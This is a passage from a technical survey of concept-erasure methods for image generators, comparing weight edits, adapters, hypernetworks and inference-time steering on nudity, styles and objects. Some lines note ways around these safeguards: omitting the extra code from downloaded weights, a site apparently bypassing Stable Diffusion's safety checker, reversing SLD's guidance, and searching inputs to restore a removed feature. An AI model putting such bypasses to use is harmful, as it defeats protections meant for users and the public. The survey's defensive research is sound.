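A smaller test suggests that the partial subtraction in step 3 contributes a lot. Without it, the model forgot 43% of the facts it was meant to forget and retained 90% of those it was meant to keep. With it, the model forgot 71% and retained 76%. When dimensions in the attention layers were zeroed instead, the model forgot 70% but retained only 54%.

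MAAT's advantage is smaller in other tests. With Gemma 3-4B, it achieved 64.0% forgetting and 61.8% retention. With Llama on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographical facts, it achieved 67.5% forgetting and 46.6% retention, hardly better than the 67.0% and 45.1% from further training on retained facts.

The experiment also tests an easier problem than usual, because everything to be forgotten was in an adapter the team had just trained. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, learned Van Gogh's style in its original training, so a developer who wanted to subtract the style would first have to create a weight change that captures it, as Pham and colleagues did.

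### Directions in the weights of adapters

Rank dimensions divide an adapter mathematically, but they may not correspond to anything a person could name. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) compares a very large number of adapters to look for directions that do.

The project trained about 65,000 rank-one LoRAs on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each teaching the model one synthetic person's face. Each adapter has 100,000 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 100,000 dimensions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, reduces this to a 1,000-dimensional space called weights2weights.

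Each face comes with labels, such as whether the person has a beard. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the adapters of bearded people from the rest, and the direction n perpendicular to that boundary is the direction for beards. The edit is

θ_edit = θ + αn

where θ is one person's adapter. A positive α adds the attribute and a negative one takes it away. The result is a new adapter, so the change persists in every later picture of that person.

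The edited person usually stays more recognisable than with other methods. After an edit to narrow the eyes, similarity between the faces before and after was 0.72, compared with 0.52 when the prompt asked for small eyes. LPIPS, which measures how much the whole picture changed, was 0.19 for the edit and 0.32 for the prompt. However, editing a person's gender changed the picture about as much as prompting did.

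Attributes that often occur together in the training faces, such as being male and having a beard, have partly overlapping directions, so removing one can affect the other. This overlap shrinks as the number of adapters grows. Smaller collections can still work, and the project found usable directions from 120 adapters for dog breeds and 197 for types of car. The main limitation for erasure is that these directions edit a subject someone has added to the model, and don't remove a face the base model could already generate.

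### Concept Sliders

A developer who wants only one direction can train it directly, without thousands of adapters. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a LoRA to move a subject towards one attribute and away from its opposite. For a slider that ages people, the subject is "person" and the attributes are "old" and "young". The adapted model learns to predict

e_new = e_old(subject) + η(e_old(positive) − e_old(negative))

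where η is a constant that sets the size of the change. ESD is a special case. If the subject and the negative attribute are both the target, the positive attribute is the empty prompt and η = 1 + h, the formula reduces to ESD's training target.

The user sets the adapter's strength with a multiplier when generating an image. Doubling the multiplier strengthens the edit, and making it negative reverses the edit, so the same adapter can make people older or younger. With ESD, changing the strength requires training the model again. To preserve the image's layout, Gandikota and colleagues leave the adapter off for the first steps of generation, although this weakens the edit.

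A single pair of prompts can capture more than the intended attribute, because the model may associate age with a particular race or gender. Training therefore repeats the comparison for several groups, such as an old and a young person of each race, and adds the differences. An age edit also changed race or gender in 10% of images with this safeguard and 36% without it. The figure was 19% with full weight changes instead of low-rank ones.

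For attributes that are hard to describe in words, training fits the adapter to pairs of pictures, using a negative multiplier for one picture and a positive multiplier for the other. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) applies the same idea to a newer image editor, where the multiplier's sign switches the lights in a scene on or off. *FreeSliders* (2025) gets similar control without training.

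Sliders can remove a fault as well as a concept. Stable Diffusion XL often produced hands with missing or extra fingers, so Gandikota and colleagues trained a slider towards "realistic hands, five fingers" and away from "poorly drawn hands". Human raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 pictures made without the slider and in 22% of 150 made with it. The team also combined up to 50 sliders, but their evidence for this is mainly sample pictures.

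### Generating an adapter for each prompt

A slider or a subtracted vector applies the same change to every prompt unless someone adjusts it. SPM's gate varies the strength of the change with the prompt, but each adapter has only one direction. A developer must also train a separate adapter for every target. Wójcik and colleagues replace these adapters with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network.

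The hypernetwork UnHype takes CLIP's 768-number vector for the prompt and generates a complete LoRA. If cats are the target, the LoRA for "a photo of a cat" makes the model draw the anchor, such as a forest, instead. For "a photo of a dog", UnHype should generate weights close to zero, so the model draws the dog as before.

UnHype trains its hypernetwork H to predict how an adapter would change during training, which avoids having to train a set of finished adapters to use as examples. H takes a prompt c and a step number s from 0 to 300, and H(c, s) represents the adapter that s steps of training on c would have produced.

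The loss for that imagined training has the same form as SPM's erasing loss. Ordinary gradient descent would change the adapter at each step by −η∇L, where L is this loss and η is now the learning rate. UnHype requires the hypernetwork's own change between two neighbouring steps to match, by minimising

‖H(c, s + 1) − H(c, s) + η∇L‖²

Suppose the adapter had a single weight, with the loss (θ − 1)² and a learning rate η = 0.1. If the hypernetwork outputs 0.2 at some step, the gradient there is −1.6, so the output at the next step should be 0.36. Training repeats this check at random steps and for different targets, and the hypernetwork gradually learns the whole path without needing a finished adapter.

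A second loss protects the retained concepts by keeping H(c, s) equal to H(c, 0) at every step, so the adapter stays at its starting point near zero. When a user enters a prompt, the program runs the hypernetwork once with s = 300 and uses the resulting adapter for the whole image. On Stable Diffusion, the adapter changes only the prediction made with the prompt. FLUX.1-dev doesn't make a separate prediction with an empty prompt in the usual way, so the adapter applies throughout.

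### How UnHype compares with trained adapters

The table compares UnHype with MACE. The object results are averages for airplanes, ships and birds, each erased from its own copy of the model. The celebrity results come from one hypernetwork that erased 100 people at once, with "a man" or "a woman" as the anchor. The nudity rows give the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images generated from the I2P prompts.

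| Test | Unedited | MACE | UnHype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased objects recognised (lower is better) | 98.14% | 9.14% | 6.61% |
| Erased objects recognised, from synonyms (lower is better) | 84.90% | 12.01% | 7.67% |
| Other objects recognised (higher is better) | 98.69% | 96.73% | 96.20% |
| Erased celebrities recognised (lower is better) | n/a | 3.52% | 0.46% |
| Retained celebrities recognised (higher is better) | n/a | 81.81% | 86.35% |
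| Nudity detections, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (lower is better) | 743 | 111 | 8 |
| Nudity detections, FLUX.1-dev (lower is better) | 605 | 256 | 32 |

The celebrity result is the most impressive because UnHype improves on both measures and needs only one round of training for all hundred people. However, each prompt named only one person. A prompt that names both an erased celebrity and a retained one could be harder, since one adapter applies to the whole picture.

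The FLUX result probably overstates how much nudity the edit removed. The training targets for that version included "feet", with shoes as the anchor, and "belly", and NudeNet counts both as exposed body parts. Two thirds of the detections on the unedited model were in the category for parts common to both sexes, so part of the improvement may come from covering feet and midriffs.

UnHype can also erase a concept while keeping most similar ones, though it sometimes fails badly. In one test, Wójcik and colleagues erased two of five similar classes in each of five groups, such as dogs, fruits and boats. A classifier recognised the erased classes in 9.0% of pictures and the retained ones in 83.3%, close to the unedited model's 86.6%. UCE reduced recognition of the erased classes further, to 2.9%, but also reduced recognition of the retained ones to 5.6%. UnHype's retention varied widely between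 classes. Erasing golden and Labrador retrievers left German shepherds and pugs intact, but recognition of Chesapeake Bay retrievers fell from 93.3% to 16.0%.

The same problem occurs with words. After UnHype erased nudity, prompts for nude lipstick, a naked mole rat and an anatomy textbook sometimes produced altered pictures. The choice of anchor affects how far such damage spreads. With an empty prompt as the anchor, erased objects turned into meaningless textures and related objects became less recognisable, as hand saws and power drills did when "chain saw" was erased. Using a broader category as the anchor, such as "a sports ball" for "golf ball", left related objects intact.

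Generating the adapter adds little time to each image. On an A100 processor, an image took 2.54 seconds with the original model, 2.66 with an ordinary LoRA loaded separately and 2.69 with UnHype, 5.8% longer than with the original. The hypernetwork runs only once per image, before the 50 denoising steps begin.

Training UnHype takes 148 minutes on a consumer graphics card, compared with 41 minutes for ESD and less than half a minute for RECE. Wójcik and colleagues report that the time is about the same for one target as for a hundred, so UnHype is most useful for long lists of targets. As with SPM's gate, a developer can't merge the adapter into the model, because it is different for every prompt.

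## Changing the model's internal state while it generates

UnHype generates an adapter for every prompt, but someone must first train its hypernetwork. Other methods leave the stored weights alone and change what the model computes while generating each image. Most of them need no training, so a developer can add a target in seconds. They differ mainly in what they change: the text embedding (the list of vectors the text encoder makes from the prompt), the noise prediction, the value vectors in cross-attention, or the activations in the denoiser.

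### Changing the text embedding

An edit to the text embedding can take effect before the denoiser starts, but it requires identifying which part of the embedding to change. SuppressEOT (2024) relies on the user to point out the words that name the target. Wang, Li and colleagues note in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) that this makes the method unsuitable for automatic use. *MapRoute* (2026) passes the embedding through small mapping modules, chosen by the prompt's similarity to the erased concepts.

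SAFREE (2025) finds the directions that unwanted terms span in the embedding space and removes those directions from the prompt's harmful tokens. It also adjusts the denoising to suit the prompt.

In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested SAFREE on 60 I2P prompts in each of seven categories, such as violence and hate. A vision-language model judged whether each picture was safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or irrelevant to the prompt, and the safety rate counts the first two as successes. SAFREE raised the average rate from 35.0% to 54.5% when it erased one category at a time, but only to 41.9% when it erased all seven together. Generating an image with SAFREE took 8.7 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the unedited model.

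### Subtracting unwanted content from the noise prediction

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third noise prediction to the two that guidance already uses. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, make this prediction, e_unsafe, from a written list of unwanted content that includes "violence", "nudity" and "drug use". The program then computes

e = e_uncond + w(e_cond − e_uncond − γ), with γ = μ(e_unsafe − e_uncond)

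The factor μ is computed separately for each entry of the latent. Where e_cond − e_unsafe is below a threshold λ, μ is the absolute value of that difference times a large constant, capped at 1. Elsewhere, μ is zero.

In the earlier example of one entry, e_uncond is 0.2, e_cond is 0.5 and w is 7.5, so ordinary guidance gives 2.45. If e_unsafe is 0.6 and λ is 0.01, the entry is below the threshold. With a constant of 1,000, μ reaches its cap of 1, so γ is 0.4. The result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55, which means the correction has reversed the prompt's effect on this entry.

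SLD usually waits several steps before it applies the correction, so that the picture's composition forms first. It also carries over part of the corrections from earlier steps, which strengthens the effect on entries it keeps pushing in the same direction. Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings, which they tested on all the I2P prompts with ten images for each prompt. Two classifiers flagged inappropriate pictures. They also measured FID, for which lower is better, on images generated from ordinary COCO captions.

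| Setting | Steps before correction starts | Images flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SLD | n/a | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.76 |

Schramowski and colleagues believe that most of the remaining 9% are false alarms. A word filter could not have achieved the same reduction, because only 1.5% of the prompts contain toxic language. SLD also reduced nudity for prompts that don't ask for anything sexual. The unedited model produced nudity in over 75% of pictures for "Japanese body", and the strong setting cut this to 12.0%.

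A simpler alternative is to replace the empty prompt with the list of unwanted content, as users do with a negative prompt. This reduced the share of images flagged to 18%, about the same as the medium setting, but it changes the images more and prevents users from supplying their own negative prompts.

SLD did much worse in the tests by Kil and colleagues. At the maximum setting, its average safety rate was 39.5%, compared with 35.0% for the unedited model. For self-harm it was only 5.0%, because 86.7% of the pictures were irrelevant to the prompt. A classifier that detects only harmful content would count such pictures as successes, so SLD's original results may be partly due to pictures that didn't match the prompt.

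The extra prediction requires running the denoiser three times per step instead of twice, so generation should take about 1.5 times as long. Wang and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds per image, compared with 0.9 for models with edited weights. Kil and colleagues measured a 3.4-fold slowdown, which probably includes other software overhead.

### Correcting only the affected part of the picture

SLD applies one broad description of harm to the whole latent. Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG), the method that Kil and colleagues propose, divides a category into narrower families. "Sexual content", for instance, includes "naked body" and "suggestive pose". Each family has a few target phrases, matching anchors such as "clothed body", and optional example images. At each step, the program does the following:

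1. It compares the direction in which the prompt pushes the noise prediction with the direction in which the unwanted category would push it. If their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.6 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, correction begins and continues until the image is finished.
2. It uses cross-attention to find where the latent responds to each family's phrases and example images. Each location goes to the family with the strongest response, which gives a mask M_f for every family f.
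3. It changes the noise prediction to e + s Σ M_f(e_anchor,f − e_target,f), where e is the guided prediction and s sets the strength.

The correction therefore pushes each affected area away from the target and towards a suitable replacement. The phrases determine the direction of the correction, and the example images only help to locate the target.

The next table compares EBSG with the other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID column gives the distance between the original model's images for ordinary captions and those generated after using each method to remove nudity.

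| Method | Safety rate, one category at a time | Safety rate, all seven together | FID (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.0% | n/a | n/a | 2.6 |
| SLD, maximum | 39.5% | 44.3% | 18.46 | 8.9 |
| SAFREE | 54.5% | 41.9% | 8.96 | 8.7 |
| EBSG | 73.6% | 73.1% | 6.31 | 14.0 |

EBSG's safety rate depends on when and where the correction is applied. Correcting at every step lowered the rate to 63.8%, and averaging all the families into one direction lowered it to 67.6%. Without the example images, it was 65.0%, still above SAFREE's.

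The safety rate includes pictures that are still partly unsafe, which makes some weak results look better. For self-harm, EBSG raised the rate from 43.3% to 58.3%, but the share of fully safe pictures fell from 11.7% to 10.0%, so the whole gain came from partly unsafe ones. The team also tuned the strength and thresholds separately for each category. The model that judged the pictures agreed with human annotators 82.6% of the time.

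EBSG is slow because it runs the denoiser about 11 times per step. Cutting the steps from 50 to 10 reduced generation time to 2.8 seconds, with a safety rate of 60.2%. Another fast setting reached 60.8% and took 4% longer than the unedited model. TRCE, which edits the weights, reached 64.8% with no slowdown, so EBSG outperforms the best weight edit only at slower settings.

### Removing the target's direction from attention values

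SLD and EBSG correct the denoiser's output. Wang and colleagues' AdaVD acts earlier, inside each cross-attention layer. It changes only the values, because the keys mostly control layout.

AdaVD needs only the target's name. It takes the text vector of the name's last token, which also carries the meaning of the tokens before it, and computes the value that the layer would give this vector. Let u be that value scaled to length one. At every step, each token's value v in the user's prompt becomes

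v' = v − (v·u)u

The dot product v·u measures how much of v points in the target's direction, and the formula subtracts that component. In the two-dimensional example, u is (1, 0), so the target's own value becomes (0, 0) and the anchor (0, 1) stays the same. The retained concept p is (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with u is 0.6, so it becomes (0, 0.8) and loses everything it had in common with the target. A prompt for an ordinary dog could similarly lose some of its dog features when the target is Snoopy.

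To limit this damage, AdaVD multiplies the subtracted part by a factor that depends on the cosine similarity between v and u:

δ = s/(1 + exp(−a(cos(v, u) − k)))

Here s is the maximum strength, k is the similarity at which δ reaches half of it, and a controls how sharply δ rises. With illustrative settings of s = 1, a = 20 and k = 0.8, δ is 0.98 for the target and 0.02 for p. The target shrinks to (0.02, 0), while p changes only slightly, to (0.59, 0.8). A vector with a similarity of 0.9 would still lose 88% of the part it shares with the target.

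This works well for cartoon characters. Erasing Snoopy lowered his CLIP score from 28.51 to 20.28, slightly below MACE's 20.78. SLD hardly removed him, with a score of 27.84. FID against the original model's pictures was 5.72 for Mickey Mouse and 2.32 for dogs, compared with 33.06 and 19.61 for SPM.

AdaVD erases some painters' styles less thoroughly. It lowered the score for Monet's style from 29.02 to 26.30, whereas Concept Ablation lowered it to 24.53. But AdaVD changed images in other painters' styles far less. After Monet was erased, the FID for Picasso was 6.50 with AdaVD and 132.10 with Concept Ablation. AdaVD took 1.8 seconds to generate an image with ten targets erased, twice as long as a model with edited weights.

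### Protecting what concepts share

AdaVD's factor weakens the edit for related concepts but doesn't change its direction. CARE, the method from *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, separates the target's identity from the structure it shares with other concepts.

*RASteer* (2026) has a similar aim, but edits the output of cross-attention at each location in the picture. It builds on CASteer, which finds the target's direction f by comparing average activations for paired prompts with and without the target. CASteer then changes an activation c to

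c' = c − β max(f·c, 0) f

where β sets the strength. Activations that point away from the target don't change, but those of a retained concept that partly points towards it do. *RASteer* therefore removes from f the part that it shares with the retained concepts' directions. The more they overlap, as measured, the more the method adjusts how much of that part it takes out.

In the two-dimensional example, f is (1, 0). Removing all of the part it shares with p and rescaling the rest to length one gives (0.8, −0.6), the direction SPEED would use to protect p. But removing the target's component along this direction leaves (0.36, 0.48), the part of the target that points in p's direction. Fully protecting a close relative therefore leaves some of the target in place, as it does with closed-form edits.

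### Adapting AdaVD to other concepts and models

Nudity is harder to locate in a prompt than a named character such as Snoopy. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the values of different tokens to zero to see which ones mattered for each concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the values of the prompt's words removed Snoopy, while zeroing those of the end markers worked better against nudity. Neither worked reliably in FLUX, because its T5 encoder spreads the meaning across the whole prompt.

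Uni-AdaVD therefore computes the target's direction differently in each case. For a named character in CLIP, it uses the last token of the name, as AdaVD does. For nudity, it averages the vectors from the target's last token to the end marker, and for T5 it averages the vectors of all the real words. It also sets a separate similarity threshold k for each layer. In FLUX, where text and image features pass through attention together, it changes only the values that come from the text. The same approach extends to generators that don't use diffusion.

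On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Uni-AdaVD reduced nudity detections from 406 to 26, compared with 95 for AdaVD. It also altered ordinary pictures more, with an FID of 17.23 against AdaVD's 11.10. On FLUX, Uni-AdaVD reduced detections from 460 to 146.

Using separate thresholds for different layers made a large difference when erasing Snoopy from FLUX. With a single threshold, the CLIP score for Snoopy was 24.99 and the FID for dogs was 34.56 (lower is better for both). Separate thresholds reduced these to 20.10 and 9.25. Editing the keys as well as the values hardly improved the removal but raised the FID for dogs to 78.22.

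Uni-AdaVD acts only in the first six of 30 steps, which should also make it faster than editing at every step. Zhou and colleagues found that starting after the sixth step did not reliably remove Snoopy, because the early steps had already determined the picture's main content. This may help explain why SLD, which usually starts after a delay, removed so little of Snoopy.

### Suppressing features in hidden activations

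A direction computed from a name can mix several things that the model associates with that name. SAeUron looks for narrower features in the model's activations. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. For an activation x, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

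The matrix W_enc measures how strongly each feature is present, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. W_dec then rebuilds the activation from those values, and b is a constant vector. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible, using activations from all 50 steps of many generated pictures, and needs no labels for the features.

To find the features for a target, the program compares each feature's average share of the total activation in pictures with the target and in pictures without it. Few features score highly, and the method selected an average of 1.9 per object. A developer can check the selected features before using them by mapping where each one is active in a picture. The map for a "butterfly" feature should cover the butterfly and little else.

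During generation, the autoencoder sits after one cross-attention block and processes its output at every step. When a selected feature is more active than usual, SAeUron multiplies it by a negative number, which steers generation away from the target. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct passes through unchanged.

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. In the table, "removed" is the share of target pictures in which a classifier no longer recognised the target. "Same kind kept" is accuracy on the other styles after a style edit, or on the other objects after an object edit. Higher is better in every column.

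| Method | Style removed | Same kind kept | Object removed | Same kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 92.15% | 55.78% |
| UCE | 98.40% | 60.22% | 94.31% | 39.35% |
| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 86.91% | 96.35% |
| SPM | 60.94% | 92.39% | 71.25% | 90.79% |
| SuppressEOT | 56.90% | 94.68% | 23.25% | 95.57% |
| SAeUron | 96.76% | 98.70% | 84.23% | 90.05% |

SAeUron has the best balance for styles, but SalUn does better on both measures for objects. Removing an object with SAeUron also affected styles. The classifier then recognised the style in only 76.78% of pictures, compared with 99.59% for SalUn.

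The benchmark suits SAeUron because its autoencoders were trained on the same styles and objects, though with different prompts. Cywiński and Deja found that SAeUron could also remove some concepts that were missing from that training, but less accurately. SAeUron makes generation about 10% slower, and its autoencoders take up 0.2 GB. The activations collected to train them take up much more storage.

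A concept may also be spread over several features, which makes it harder to choose what to suppress. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with labelled concepts so that each concept corresponds to one feature. It reports that this reduces the search for suitable settings by 96.67% compared with the best earlier method of this type.

### Hosted services and downloaded models

These methods suit a company that runs the model itself and often changes its list of targets. AdaVD takes 4 seconds to prepare ten targets, and the owner of an EBSG system can change its policy by editing phrases and example images. Switching off the extra code restores the original model exactly.

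The drawback is that the edit has to be repeated for every image. Wang and colleagues found that MACE took 535 seconds to erase ten concepts but then added nothing to generation time, while AdaVD added about 0.9 seconds per image. AdaVD therefore saves computing time only if the list of concepts to erase changes at least once every 590 images or so. A company running a busy service with a stable list would do better to edit the weights, unless it values AdaVD's smaller effect on other concepts.

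As with gated adapters, anyone who holds the weights can leave out the extra code. The public website lexica.art may have done this with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which withholds inappropriate pictures after generation. When Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts there that they knew would trigger the checker, the site generated the pictures, apparently without restriction. They also warn that someone could reverse the direction of SLD's guidance to make a model produce mainly inappropriate content.

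## Applying the methods to other kinds of generator

Most of the methods described so far locate the target through the words of a prompt, then change how those words affect the denoiser. Older image generators often take no prompt. Newer ones mix text and image features throughout the network, predict something other than noise, or finish a picture in four steps or fewer. Each difference removes or changes something that an erasure method depends on.

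### Editing one rule in a generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a vector of random numbers into a picture, against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish those pictures from real ones. After training, the generator produces each picture in a single pass. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder to compress pictures into vectors and a decoder to rebuild the pictures from them. Training also keeps the vectors close to a simple random distribution, so the decoder can turn a vector drawn from that distribution into a new picture.

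The GANs and VAEs in the early erasure experiments had no text input, so a developer had to point out the unwanted feature in pictures. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, did this by treating one layer of a GAN as a memory. At each location in the picture, the layer receives a vector k (the key) and computes v = Wk (the value), which determines what appears there. To change one rule, the program takes the key k* for a context, such as the top of a tower, and a new value v*. It then looks for the matrix W that minimises

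Σ‖W k − W_old k‖², subject to W k* = v*

where the sum runs over the keys the layer normally receives. The solution is

W = W_old + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with C = Σ k kᵀ

The vector Λ takes whatever value makes W k* equal v*. The change is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

UCE later used almost the same objective for text, but it balances the new output against the old ones instead of requiring the new output exactly. In the two-dimensional example, with p and the anchor as the keys to preserve, UCE moved the target only to (0.18, 0.82). The formula of Bau and colleagues sends it exactly to (0, 1), but also moves p to (0.23, 1.17) and the anchor to (0.29, 0.71). Real layers contain nonlinear steps, so in practice the program fixes the direction C⁻¹k* and finds Λ by gradient descent.

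One test removed watermarks from the output of a StyleGAN2 model that generated pictures of churches. The model had learned to reproduce the marks that stock-photo companies print on their pictures. Of 1,000 generated images, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. After a rank-one edit based on ten annotated images, none did. Switching off the 60 units most associated with the text left four watermarks at the bottom and began to alter the buildings.

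The restriction to a single direction in one layer also limited side effects. When the team replaced domes with spires, the edit changed 92.0% of dome pixels correctly, compared with 41.2% after fine-tuning all the weights on the same examples. Outside the domes, LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, was 0.02 for the edit and 0.36 for fine-tuning. Turning domes into trees was harder, and only 48.7% of the pixels changed as intended. An edit took about eight seconds. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied the technique to classifiers, for example to make one recognise cars with wooden wheels.

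### Removing features from generated faces

A watermark has a definite place in the picture, but a hairstyle or a beard varies from face to face. Moon, Cho and Kim (2024), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, look for such features in the generator's random input vectors:

1. A user marks the generated faces that have the feature. The program averages the input vectors of the marked faces, subtracts the average for the unmarked ones, and scales the result to a direction n of length one.
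2. For any input z, the dot product n·z measures how strongly the feature should appear. A threshold t separates faces with the feature from faces without it.
3. A copy of the generator then trains on random inputs. Below the threshold, it learns to reproduce the original's picture. Above it, it learns to produce the picture that the original makes from z − (n·z − t)n, an input shifted back to the threshold.

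The edited weights therefore carry out the shift themselves, and nobody can skip it by changing the input code.

Editing a StyleGAN trained on portraits reduced the share of faces with glasses from 6.16% to 0.19%, and the share with beards from 21.96% to 1.37%. FID rose by three to five points. For two other models, a GAN and a VAE, the team compared the edit with training on faces that lacked the feature. Bangs (a fringe) appeared in 0.42% of the edited GAN's faces and 0.49% of the comparison model's. The edited VAE did worse than its comparison model on beards, which appeared in 2.41% of its faces against 1.09%.

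Human judgements were less favourable. Thirteen people each marked whether 500 faces had glasses, and the team edited a separate model for each person. The participants then compared pictures made from the same input before and after the edit. They saw no change except the glasses in 45% of pairs, one or two other changes in 43%, and more than two in 12%. People with glasses in the training photographs tended to be older, so the direction for glasses also affected age. An attacker can also bring back some of the removed feature by searching for suitable inputs. In one edited GAN, such a search raised the share of faces with bangs from 0.96% to 5.54%, compared with a rise from 3.54% to 14.28% in the original.

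Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt then Unlearn*, look for a direction in the weights instead. They first fine-tune copies of the generator until they produce only faces with the unwanted feature. Moving the original weights the opposite way, which they call extrapolation, amounts to subtracting a task vector, and it damages the pictures. Their second stage therefore trains the original generator on the unmarked faces with the ordinary GAN loss plus a repulsion term:

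exp(−α‖θ − θ_N‖²)

Here θ denotes the generator's weights and θ_N those of an adapted copy. The repulsion fades as θ moves away from θ_N, at a rate set by α, so it doesn't keep pushing the weights away indefinitely.

The table shows their results for StyleGAN2. Each cell gives the percentage fall in the number of faces with the feature, followed by the FID, which was 5.3 for the original model.

| Feature | Retraining without it | Extrapolation | Adapt then Unlearn |
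|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 84.47% / 7.58 | 89.54% / 11.54 | 90.45% / 11.16 |
| Hats | 98.65% / 6.35 | 94.35% / 12.18 | 94.40% / 9.45 |
| Baldness | 72.13% / 7.18 | 94.44% / 23.44 | 93.97% / 11.07 |
| Glasses | 58.57% / 6.50 | 92.80% / 23.70 | 93.63% / 9.66 |

The second stage removed about as much as extrapolation but preserved image quality better, especially for baldness and glasses. Without the repulsion term, the figure for hats fell to 84.68%. Retraining gave the best images but removed less than the edit in three of the four cases, perhaps because the filtered data still contained some images with the feature.

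These results are now mostly of historical interest. Each generator produced one kind of image and could not be prompted for a named person or an unusual scene. An edit only had to preserve other faces, which is a far smaller task than preserving the whole range of a text-to-image model.

### When text and image share attention

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it. Text enters only through cross-attention. Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use a transformer, which splits the latent into small patches and treats each patch as a token. Their joint-attention layers compute queries, keys and values with separate matrices for text and image tokens, then combine the two sets so that every token can attend to every other. Text vectors therefore pick up information from the image as they pass through the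 network.

This is a problem for closed-form edits, which assume that a word's vector is the same for every image and every step. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) could apply UCE and SPEED only to the first layers that bring text into the transformer. Editing the values during generation still works if the edit is limited to the text values. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the values for "cat" and "dog" in FLUX, the animal changed, while swapping the keys had little effect. Erasing Snoopy from the image values instead of the text values raised the FID for dogs from 9.25 to 161.63 and ruined the pictures.

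Some models process both kinds of token with the same weights. According to *Z-Erase*, applying earlier erasure methods directly to these single-stream models typically makes generation collapse.

The training target has changed as well. A flow-matching model mixes a clean latent x with noise ε in a straight line and learns the velocity v between them:

z = (1 − σ)x + σε,  v = ε − x

The noise level σ runs from 0 for the clean latent to 1 for pure noise. A predicted velocity v still gives an estimate of the clean latent, z − σv, so ESD's formula works with velocities in place of noise predictions. Guidance is less straightforward because FLUX.1-dev takes the guidance scale as an input and produces an already guided prediction in one pass.

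### EraseAnything

*EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first erasure method designed for these models. It trains a LoRA, alternating between erasing the target and repairing the resulting damage. The erasing step combines ESD's loss, expressed in terms of velocities, with a penalty on attention from other tokens to the target's words. This penalty acts inside the transformer, so the method doesn't rely only on changing the final prediction.

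The repair step continues ordinary training on pictures of other concepts and adds a contrastive loss, which *FlowErase-RL* gives as

log(Σ exp(F_target·F_other/τ) / exp(F_target·F_synonym/τ))

Each F is a set of attention features, the sum runs over several unrelated concepts, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss is low when the target's features resemble a synonym's and differ from those of the unrelated concepts. This should stop the edit from affecting those concepts.

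Choosing the unrelated concepts is also harder than before. SPM picked them by their similarity to the target in CLIP's vectors, but the T5 encoder represents whole sentences, which makes such similarities less reliable. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, have a language model choose the concepts instead. They also replace the alternation with a direct limit on damage. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasing loss and g_p that of the preserving loss. Each update follows

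d = g_e + λg_p, with λ = max(0, (−g_p·g_e − ε)/‖g_p‖²)

where ε is now the damage allowed per step. Suppose g_e = (1, 0) and g_p = (−0.6, 0.8). The two conflict, since their dot product is −0.6. At ε = 0, λ is 0.6 and the update becomes (0.64, 0.48), which is perpendicular to g_p and so, to a first approximation, does no harm. At ε = 0.1 the update is (0.7, 0.4), which erases a little faster and does a little damage.

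Independent tests give conflicting results on whether EraseAnything improves on ESD. The table combines three of these tests, all on FLUX. The rows for objects come from *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which proposes a rival method. They are averages over ten sets of three objects erased together.

| Test | Unedited | ESD | EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detections, Zhou and colleagues (lower is better) | 460 | 375 | 126 |
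| Images with nudity, Ziv and Sharif (lower is better) | 25.6% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Erased objects recognised (lower is better) | 88% | 23% | 21% |
| Other objects recognised (higher is better) | n/a | 69% | 55% |

ESD hardly worked in the first test but beat EraseAnything in the second. Ziv and Sharif searched for the best guidance strength and learning rate for each method, which may explain much of the difference. So ESD, a method from 2023, can still remove nudity from a transformer with suitable settings. EraseAnything removed named characters well in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. It lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.08 to 18.30, more than ESD or Uni-AdaVD did, but it altered pictures of dogs about three times as much as Uni-AdaVD did.

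### Models that generate in a few steps

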